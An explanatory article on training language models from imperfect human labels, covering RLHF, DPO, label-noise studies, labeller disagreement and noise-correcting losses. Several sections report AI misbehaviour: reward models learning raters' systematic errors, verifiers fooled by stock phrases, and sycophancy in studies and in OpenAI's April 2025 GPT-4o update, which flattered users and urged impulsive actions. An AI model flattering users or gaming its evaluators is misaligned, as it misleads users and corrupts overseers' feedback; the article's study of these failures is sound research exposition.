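# Training AI on imperfect human labels and making AI outputs easier for people to judge

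## How human labels train a model, and how they can be wrong

AI developers train their models partly on human judgement. A person reads what a model has written and corrects it, rates it or picks it over another answer. A training program then adjusts the model to produce more of what people approved. The person is called a labeller, and each judgement is called a label. Labels are a large part of how developers turn a language model, which at first only predicts how a text will continue, into an assistant that answers questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a large model without this further training gave the right name, then continued with fragments about senators, executive orders and the calendar. A model of the same size that had been through the further training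 answered in two sentences.

Labellers make more mistakes as questions get harder. The training program has only their labels and no access to the ground truth (the correct verdict on an answer, known independently of the labeller).

### Three kinds of label

A labeller can write the answer herself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. The developers first trained the model to imitate, word by word, written demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. If a demonstration contains a mistake, the developers also train the model to imitate the mistake.

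People can't demonstrate a behaviour they can't perform, which limits what a model can learn from demonstrations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons instead, to train behaviour that people can recognise but not perform. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train the robot to do a backflip. The equivalent for a language model is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for which is better. Ouyang and colleagues collected these pairs by having labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time (a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs).

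The easiest label to collect is a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. Most feedback takes this form, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), because users normally see one answer and react to it. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) devised a way to train on these labels directly, by raising the probability of approved answers and lowering that of rejected ones. They split preference pairs into separate approvals and rejections, and models trained on these did as well as or better than models trained on the intact pairs, at sizes from 1 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

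The form of a label affects what can go wrong with it. A labeller judging a single answer can approve one that is wrong. Preference labels only rank answers, so when both answers are wrong, the labeller still picks the less bad one, and the data doesn't show that both were wrong.

### One preference pair, from click to changed model

Suppose the prompt is "How many days did February have in 1900?" Answer A gives 28 and the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Answer B gives 29 because 1900 is divisible by 4. A is right, and the labeller picks it.

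Reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than people can supply by hand, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what labellers would choose. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward $r$. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts two rewards into the probability that a labeller prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

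Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of three gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

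Training makes the observed choices more probable under the reward model. For each pair, the program computes a penalty, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, and adjusts the reward model to reduce it. Suppose the reward model already scores A one point higher than B. If the labeller picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and the adjustment widens the gap slightly. If the labeller picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and the adjustment narrows the gap, about 2.7 times as strongly. A surprising label therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one, and once the reward model is fairly accurate, many of the surprising labels will be mistakes.

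Over many labels these pushes balance at the point where the predicted probability equals the share of labellers who chose A. If 73 labellers in 100 choose A, the gap settles at about one point in A's favour. But if 73 in 100 choose B, because they remember only the four-year rule, it settles at one point in favour of the wrong answer, and more labels from the same sort of people will leave it there. (No developer buys a hundred labels for one pair. The balance comes about across many similar pairs, because one network scores them all.)

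The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program raises the probability of whatever scored well. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here without a single new human label. The quantity to be maximised is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

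where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from the copy's, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that it holds the model close to the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate.

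The best possible solution multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a one-point gap in A's favour multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7.4. If the two answers were equally likely before, the model now gives A 88 times for every 12 times it gives B. If the labellers had favoured B, the same calculation would have raised the probability of B's answer, 29, instead.

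The procedure works, at least by its developers' measure. Labellers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. But because this measure also relies on human preferences, labellers could repeat in the evaluation any errors they made consistently in training.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rewrites an answer's reward as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry penalty. The developer can then train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

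*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, gave the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as an answer key or a unit test. The check can still contain human error, because the people who write the key or the test can make mistakes.

Developers now combine these methods. Lambert describes current practice as training a model first to imitate demonstrations, then on preferences, and then with RLVR for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

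### Ways a label can be wrong

A teacher marking homework can make all the kinds of error that matter here. If she accidentally ticks the wrong box, that is a random error, one unrelated to the features of the answer. If she gives neat handwriting a better mark than it deserves, that is a systematic error, which recurs with some feature of the answer, so pupils can learn it. Accepting a wrong sum is a false positive. Rejecting a correct answer, such as "0.5" when her answer sheet has "1/2", is a false negative. Both false positives and false negatives can be random or systematic, and her preference for neat handwriting produces false positives for tidy pupils and false negatives for untidy ones.

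False negatives and false positives harm training in different ways. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, study verifiers, the programs or models that accept or reject answers in RLVR. A false negative denies reward to a correct answer, which slows learning. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and the model can then learn to repeat whatever got that answer accepted. Their examples include automatic judges that accept wrong answers more readily when the text opens with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

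The standard formulas account for random errors much better than for systematic ones. Under Bradley-Terry, a labeller errs at random, and less often as the gap in quality between the options grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this too generous, so they also assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, however obvious the choice. Neither assumption covers a labeller who consistently prefers the wrong thing. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the same formula and acknowledges that omitting systematic bias could lead to poor inferences about what people prefer.

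### How much wrong labels matter

Evidence from image recognition suggests that label errors may matter little. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network trained with 100 random labels for each correct one still read 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was still 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

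A network can learn from mostly random labels if the correct label is still the most common one. With ten digits, a random label is right a tenth of the time. If images of a 4 have one correct label for every 100 random ones, then out of 101 labels, about 11 are "4" and about 10 are each of the other digits. Training averages its adjustments over batches of images, so the effects of the wrong labels roughly cancel and the small surplus of correct ones determines what the network learns. Noisier labels require more data. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Clean labels always give better results than the same number of noisy ones.

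Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the errors, so that a given digit was mislabelled as one particular other digit more often than the rest. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. However, they never made the chance of an error depend on the individual image. A 4 could be more likely to get the label "9" than any other wrong label, but that chance was the same for every 4, whether carefully or carelessly drawn.

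In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make the kind of errors this experiment leaves out: "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model trained to predict their ratings predicts better if it captures those errors too, so it learns the raters' behaviour, mistakes included, rather than what the raters wanted. A system that then maximises the predicted rating will search for cases that people misjudge. Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly learning and perfectly maximising human ratings kills the humans.

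That conclusion applies to the limiting case of perfect maximisation, and he offers no experiment for it. RLHF as practised doesn't maximise perfectly, because the KL penalty reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. One has to measure how far a real training run gets towards exploiting its raters. The earlier steps of the argument don't depend on perfect maximisation, though, and they already appear in the leap-year example.

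They also don't contradict the image experiments, which reached the same limit when a wrong label became as common as the right one. Labellers who know only that leap years come every four years are right about almost every year, so their overall error rate is tiny, but their majority label for 1900 is wrong. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm. The harm depends on whether the errors are concentrated on a recognisable kind of answer, where wrong labels can outnumber right ones.

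A second reason to be cautious about applying the image result to language models is that Rolnick and colleagues tested their networks on images of the same kind as those they had trained on. RLHF pushes a language model towards whatever the reward model scores highest, so if the reward model overrates confident nonsense, the language model produces more of it. An experiment on classifying a fixed set of images can't detect this effect.

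So the dispute is about how much of labellers' error is regular, and how much of that regular error a model learns.

### Three responses, and the studies that test them

Some researchers accept that labels contain errors and change the training to reduce their effect, for instance by estimating how often labels are wrong and correcting for it. Others try to improve the labels by showing the labeller a critique, a written list of flaws in the answer. For answer B, the critique might point out the century rule. The risk is over-reliance, where the labeller accepts the critique even when it is wrong. A third group trains models for legibility, which is how accurately and quickly a person can tell whether an answer is right by reading it. This can lead to a legibility tax, a loss of accuracy compared with a model trained only to be correct.

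The evidence comes from five kinds of study, each with different weaknesses. Some studies examine labels that people produced in real projects. The errors in these labels are genuine, but researchers can't vary them while holding everything else fixed, so it is hard to tell how they affected the model. In mathematical studies, researchers assume a pattern of error and derive its consequences exactly. Cai and colleagues, for example, assume that a verifier errs at fixed rates regardless of what the answer contains, and prove that a simple correction then recovers the true training signal on average. They also point out that real verifiers' errors can depend on content, in which case the correction leaves some bias.

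In the injected-error design, researchers corrupt a known share of correct labels and train a model on the result, as Rolnick and colleagues did. This makes the effect of the errors clear, but the artificial errors may not resemble human ones. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable model labels the data for a more capable one, so researchers don't have to invent errors. The weak model's mistakes often follow a pattern, but that pattern may differ from the one in human mistakes.

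Trials with human judges are the most direct test of critiques and legibility. People judge answers with or without help, and researchers measure how often they are right and how long they take. Researchers can only score the judges on questions with known answers, but developers have most reason to worry about labels on questions nobody knows the answer to.

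## What is observed in real labels and deployed products

People who compare the same two AI answers often disagree about which is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the individual votes behind two datasets whose earlier releases gave only the combined verdicts. For MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs and disagreed on 39% of them, a figure that leaves out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of 12,000 pairs and disagreed on 24%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

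In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, labellers had strong preferences in opposite directions. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a smaller test in which most disagreements were milder. Trained in-house labellers and people hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs, and could rate the two answers as equally good. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred one of the answers and the other group rated them equal.

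### Why disagreement is not the same as error

An agreement rate can't be converted into an error rate without further assumptions. Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions* that researchers at the AI company Anthropic agreed with the labellers on about 63% of pairs in HH-RLHF, the company's collection of about 160,000 preference pairs. If the researchers were always right, the labellers were wrong 37% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each was wrong about 24.5% of the time, because $0.755^2 + 0.245^2 \approx 0.63$. Wu estimates the noise at 10–15%. When the choice within a pair is a matter of taste, disagreement doesn't mean that either side made an error.

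Taste accounts for much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues read 50 disagreements from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. The table below omits some rarer causes, and its columns add up to more than 100% because one disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
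| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Only the row for errors suggests that somebody judged wrongly. Even there, a labeller may have spotted the error and thought it minor. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the same point, citing earlier research on language data in which disagreement often came from ambiguous wording or from differing interpretations or values.

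Agreement among labellers can also hide errors. Labellers who know only the four-year rule for leap years would all wrongly label 1900 a leap year, which would raise the dataset's agreement rate.

Disagreements of taste still matter for training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two answers' rewards should shrink towards zero as labellers approach an even split. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets and tested them on new pairs. The models favoured one answer about as decisively where labellers had disagreed as where they had agreed, even when trained on every individual vote instead of the majority verdict. A language model trained with such a reward would learn one side's taste as if everybody shared it.

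### Labellers who contradict themselves

The same person sometimes gives the same answer different scores, which differences of taste between people can't explain. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical items. In 20% of them, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Forty-four of these inconsistent cases were exact repeats. In one, a person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

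The researchers classified 25 of the 44 repeats as non-attitudes, a term from opinion research for answers people give when they have no opinion. Such scores are close to random error, so they should roughly cancel out over many labels.

They also found inconsistency that looks less random, in a dataset called PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. On pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. (The overall inconsistency rate for PluriHarms, 36%, is harder to interpret, because it includes pairs in which one request really was more harmful and should have got a higher score.)

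The PluriHarms labellers who contradicted themselves most also rated content about 13 points less harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed these labellers, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. They conclude that inconsistency leans towards permissiveness rather than being neutral noise. Another possible explanation is that the scale stops at 100, so a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Strict labellers could therefore look more reliable without being more accurate, and PluriHarms has no ground truth to check them against.

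Wu used a design that psychologists call choice blindness to test how firmly people hold these preferences. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, each read 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and picked the better answer in each pair. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to explain why. For each participant, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected.

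Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

However, people can notice a swap without objecting to it. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer on the page was not the one they had picked. In 34.5% of the swaps, the participant's explanation described their original choice, so they still had some memory of it. In 21% it described the substitute, and in most of the others it was too vague to match to either. Nine people who never objected during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% counted as missing the swap therefore probably include people who were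 confused, or too polite or hurried to complain. AI models did most of this classification, with some manual checking.

The experiment weakens the case for checking labels by showing labellers their recorded choices and asking them to confirm or explain them. Labelling platforms don't secretly swap people's choices, but if a programming mistake had reversed the labels, most of these participants would have missed it. Professional labellers might do better, partly because their software often keeps both answers on the screen. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

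### A search for wrong labels in safety datasets

Researchers can also look for errors without relabeling the data, by comparing each label with the labels on similar texts. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* for 11 datasets meant for training harmless language models. Seven contain the same set of about two million online comments, but each dataset's labels cover a different kind of harm, such as insults or threats. The other four contain conversations with AI assistants.

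Their program first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then finds each text's nearest neighbours and assumes that they all deserve the same label. A conversation labelled "safe" gets a low score if most of its neighbours are labelled "unsafe". To decide how many low-scoring texts to flag, the program estimates the overall error rate from how often neighbours' labels differ. If neighbours do deserve the same label, at least one label must be wrong whenever they differ.

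The program flagged 6.16% of labels on average, ranging from 2.2% for obscene comments to 15.1% for conversations in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Some of the flags look plainly right. In the BeaverTails dataset, a user asked how to hack Amazon to get free books, the assistant replied that this can't be done legally, and the label was "unsafe". The program estimated that BeaverTails labellers called about 15% of safe conversations unsafe and 11% of unsafe ones safe. It flagged 7% of the labels, fewer than these rates imply, and the researchers regard it as conservative.

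The highest figures reflect how the researchers prepared the data more than how well the labellers did their work. HH-RLHF labels record which of two conversations is less harmful. Zhu and colleagues split the pairs and marked the less harmful conversation "harmless", even though both might be harmful. When they kept the pairs together, the program flagged 5.4% instead of 15.1%. Using that figure lowers the average to about 5.3%. A similar problem affects Anthropic's Red-Team dataset, where the program flagged 12.4%. The researchers had cut long conversations into single exchanges and given each one the whole conversation's label, so an innocent opening question could be labelled "harmful".

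People checked only some of the flags, so the average is only an estimate of the error rate. A program like this is also better at finding isolated errors than systematic ones. If labellers misjudge a whole category of texts in the same way, neighbouring texts in that category will have the same wrong label, and the program will find no conflict to flag. An audit that flags few labels is therefore weak evidence that the labels are free of systematic errors, which are the ones a model is most likely to learn.

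### Which way people's judgements lean

To find systematic errors, researchers have to vary a feature of the answers and see how people react. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness of generated answers. People preferred the more assertive ones, and assertiveness affected how they judged the errors in an answer. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes. The study includes preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes a model more assertive.

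Ratings from a deployed product suggest that users also like being agreed with. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with such exchanges received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Where the danger was to the user's beliefs, the assistant had usually endorsed what the user already thought, and it rarely fabricated anything outright. But the ratings are voluntary, and a thumbs-up in such a conversation doesn't prove that the user was wrong to approve, because what the assistant endorsed may sometimes have been true.

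Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with accuracy more directly. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement, the "soft-sycophantic" version to affirm the user before raising any doubts, and the "hard-sycophantic" version to agree even when it had doubts.

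All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a neutral test of general knowledge. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the baseline with 60%, the soft-sycophantic version with 45% and the hard-sycophantic version with 9%.

Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions, and rated it out of five.

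| Version | Correct under pressure | Mean ratings out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | respect 3.66, satisfaction 3.76, trust 3.73 |
| Baseline | 60% | satisfaction 4.41, trust 4.26 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 9% | respect 4.47 |

People rated the objective version, which pushed back, significantly lower than all three others for respect and satisfaction, and significantly lower than the baseline for trust. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline, perhaps partly because the baseline was already agreeable. On one set of test questions, the baseline sided with the user's stated opinion 72% of the time, where an even split would be 50%.

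In a second experiment, 198 other people each wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. An AI grader rated the final emails about equal in quality whichever version gave the feedback. People's approval therefore didn't correspond to any benefit the researchers could measure, though the emails were short and may have been too easy to reveal one.

Naveed and Fain's study does not show that people prefer false answers, because nobody in it chose between a true answer and a false one. It measured accuracy on factual questions, but it measured approval in discussions of questions with no answer key, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. The objective version was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and be brief, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Even so, training on such ratings can make a model less accurate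 if blunt answers are more often the accurate ones, because the model learns to avoid bluntness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Naveed and Fain only studied what people approve of, but OpenAI trained a model on such approval. It began releasing the resulting update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong: *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

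The updated model flattered people. OpenAI said the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. At first, the company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback, which pushed the model towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI gave a more specific account on 2 May. It trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI regards this signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

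Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted those users over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

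The trial with users was not fully independent of the training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the measures for such trials, and the update had added the same kind of feedback to the training. If users tend to reward agreement, a model that has learned to agree with them will do well in the trial for the same reason it did well in training. The evaluation of InstructGPT had the same weakness.

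By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o for everyone, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

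### From biased ratings to a changed model

The episode is the clearest case of a deployed model becoming more sycophantic after its developer trained it on user approval. It doesn't show how much of the change came from the thumbs signal, because the same update also altered how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI saw memory make the sycophancy worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares the released model with one trained without the thumbs signal.

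Most studies of existing datasets have a similar weakness. They can show that people favour assertive answers or contradict themselves, but they don't test what happens when a model is trained on those labels. Zhu and colleagues did retrain models on their corrected labels. A version of the language model Llama 2 identified the more harmful of two conversations 70.2% of the time when trained on the original labels and 72.2% when trained on the corrected ones. Both versions were tested only on pairs where the original and corrected labels agreed. The improvement suggests that the wrong labels did some harm, but the model was only trained to compare existing conversations, not to write answers that people approve of. Theoretical work that Wu cites finds that training a model to write such answers, through RLHF, can amplify sycophancy when the labels are biased towards it.

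## What the mathematics says about learning from wrong labels

In the simplest model of a wrong label, a labeller decides which of two answers is better and then, with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, accidentally clicks the other one. This error is purely random, and we can calculate exactly how it affects a reward model.

### Random flips shrink the gap but keep the order

Let $p$ be the probability that a labeller who never slips would pick A over B. The dataset records a vote for A either when she prefers A and clicks correctly, or when she prefers B and slips:

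$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, A wins 74% of the recorded votes instead of 90%. Under Bradley-Terry, the learned gap between the two rewards is the log-odds of A winning a recorded vote, which is $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2.20$ with clean labels and 1.05 with the flipped ones. A still gets the higher reward, because flipping multiplies the distance from an even split by $1-2\varepsilon$, which is positive as long as labellers make mistakes less than half the time.

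A smaller gap also makes the model give the worse answer more often. With $\beta$ at 0.5, RLHF's best solution multiplies the odds of A over B by about 81 if the gap is 2.20, but only by about 8 if it is 1.05, the gap learned from flipped labels.

A developer could lower $\beta$ to strengthen the effect of every gap, but this wouldn't exactly undo the flips, which shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. With 20% flips, a small gap of 0.41 (a 60–40 preference) falls to 0.24, a loss of about 40%. A large gap of 4.60 (99–1) falls to 1.35, a loss of about 70%. After the flips, no gap can exceed 1.39, because no answer can win more than 80% of the votes.

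The shrunken gaps also no longer add up. Suppose A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, so A leads C by 4.39. After 20% of the votes are flipped, they imply leads of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. No three rewards can produce all three of these leads, so the reward model can only approximate them.

### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows $\varepsilon$ can adjust the penalty to allow for it. When the recorded label favours A, the usual Bradley-Terry penalty is $L(A \succ B)$, and the opposite label would have given $L(B \succ A)$. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares two adjusted penalties for direct preference optimisation, both of which also work for training a reward model.

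$$L_{\text{smoothed}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(A \succ B) + \varepsilon\,L(B \succ A)$$

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A \succ B) - \varepsilon\,L(B \succ A)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Mitchell proposed the smoothed version in 2023 as conservative DPO. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, it counts each label as 80% of a vote for the recorded winner and 20% of a vote for the loser. This stops the model from becoming extremely confident because of one click, but it doesn't undo the flips. Mixing in reversed votes has the same effect as randomly flipping the labels a second time, so the 74% in the example becomes 64% and the gap shrinks again, from 1.05 to 0.59.

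The corrected version subtracts the reversed penalty instead of adding it. To see why this works, suppose A is the label the labeller intended, and write $a$ for $L(A \succ B)$ and $b$ for $L(B \succ A)$. The average penalty over her possible slips is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left[(1-\varepsilon)a - \varepsilon b\right] + \varepsilon\left[(1-\varepsilon)b - \varepsilon a\right]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,a = a$$

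The terms in $b$ cancel, leaving the penalty from a clean label, so the estimate is unbiased. With enough labels, training on it restores the gap of 2.20.

The drawback of the correction is higher variance. In the earlier example of a pair scored one point apart, the ordinary penalties were 0.31 for a label that agrees with the model and 1.31 for one that disagrees. The corrected penalties are −0.02 and 1.65. Their average is right, but the gap between them has grown from 1 to 1.67, a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The variance grows by the square of that factor, about 2.8. Every label, including the wrong ones, now changes the model more. In the ordinary DPO loss, the weight on a label's update is never more than 1. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the correction adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to this weight, which is 0.33 at 20% flips and 2 at 40%.

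More labels can average out the extra variance. For a simplified class of language model, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the corrected method needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as ordinary DPO with clean ones. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of the labels are flipped, and 25 times when 40% are.

The proof assumes the developer knows the flip rate. In practice, the researchers suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. Guessing too low is fairly harmless. If labellers flip 20% of labels and the developer assumes 10%, the correction turns the observed 74% into 80% instead of 90%. If the developer assumes 30%, it turns 74% into 110%. No finite gap between the two rewards corresponds to 110%, so training keeps pushing them apart.

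Something similar can happen even with the right rate when each pair has only one label. The subtracted term grows with the model's confidence, so a flexible enough model can lower the penalty indefinitely by becoming more certain of every recorded label, flipped or not. The proof avoids this by assuming a limit on the size of the model's scores.

### Learning the order without any correction

If the only aim is to rank answers correctly, the developer may not need to correct anything. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study ordinary DPO and two related methods after a limited number of training steps. They assume that prompts fall into two clusters in the model's internal representation. In one cluster the preferred response is a particular token (a word or piece of a word), and in the other cluster the preference is reversed. They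 prove that with high probability the trained model misranks almost no new pairs, provided that

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of labelled pairs and $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. The $O$ leaves out a constant, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate how many labels to buy. The formula does show that more data lets the model tolerate flip rates closer to one half, and that looser clusters require more data to tolerate the same rate. At exactly one half, the labels carry no information and the expected error is 50%.

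Im and Li also prove a version for labellers who make mistakes because they are unsure, not careless, and so err more often on close calls. They cite estimates that over 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, higher than Wu's 10–15%. Even a 25% error rate would be well within the range the theorem covers, given enough data and clear enough clusters.

The result resembles the one for handwritten digits and has similar limits. To support the cluster assumption, Im and Li checked the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B on short statements that express a persona's views, and found them tightly grouped around a common direction. Representations of long answers to open questions may be less tightly grouped. The theorem also covers only whether the model ranks the better answer first. A model can rank every pair correctly even if the gaps between its rewards for better and worse answers have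 all shrunk by half, but RLHF with that reward would produce more bad answers. Every theorem so far also assumes that the more common label is the right one.

### Estimating each labeller's reliability

Using one flip rate for a whole dataset assumes that all labellers are equally careful. Suppose Ann is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and Bob and Carl are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote among the three is right 79% of the time, which is worse than asking Ann alone. A developer who knew these figures could weight each person's vote by their log-odds of being right. Ann's vote would count 2.20 and the others' 0.41 each, so her answer would prevail even when both of them disagreed with her. She would be right in 80% of those cases.

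Developers rarely know labellers' error rates, but they can estimate them from how often labellers agree. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Dawid and Skene (1979), who estimated each labeller's error rates without an answer key. The method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority votes, and compares each labeller's answers with them. It then recomputes the answers, giving reliable labellers more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

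A short calculation shows why agreement is enough. If two labellers with accuracies $a$ and $b$ make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives $(2a-1)(2b-1)$. Ann agrees with Bob 58% of the time and with Carl 58% of the time, while Bob and Carl agree 52% of the time, so the three products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two products that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives $(2a-1)^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$, where $a$ is Ann's accuracy. If she is right more often than wrong, $2a-1 = 0.8$ and her accuracy is 90%.

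The calculation fails badly if labellers make the same mistakes. Suppose Bob and Carl learned the subject from the same bad textbook and now always give the same answers, which are still right 60% of the time. With the same equations, Bob and Carl's estimated accuracy becomes 100% and Ann's becomes 58%. In the leap-year example, the few labellers who know the century rule would look less reliable than the others on years such as 1900.

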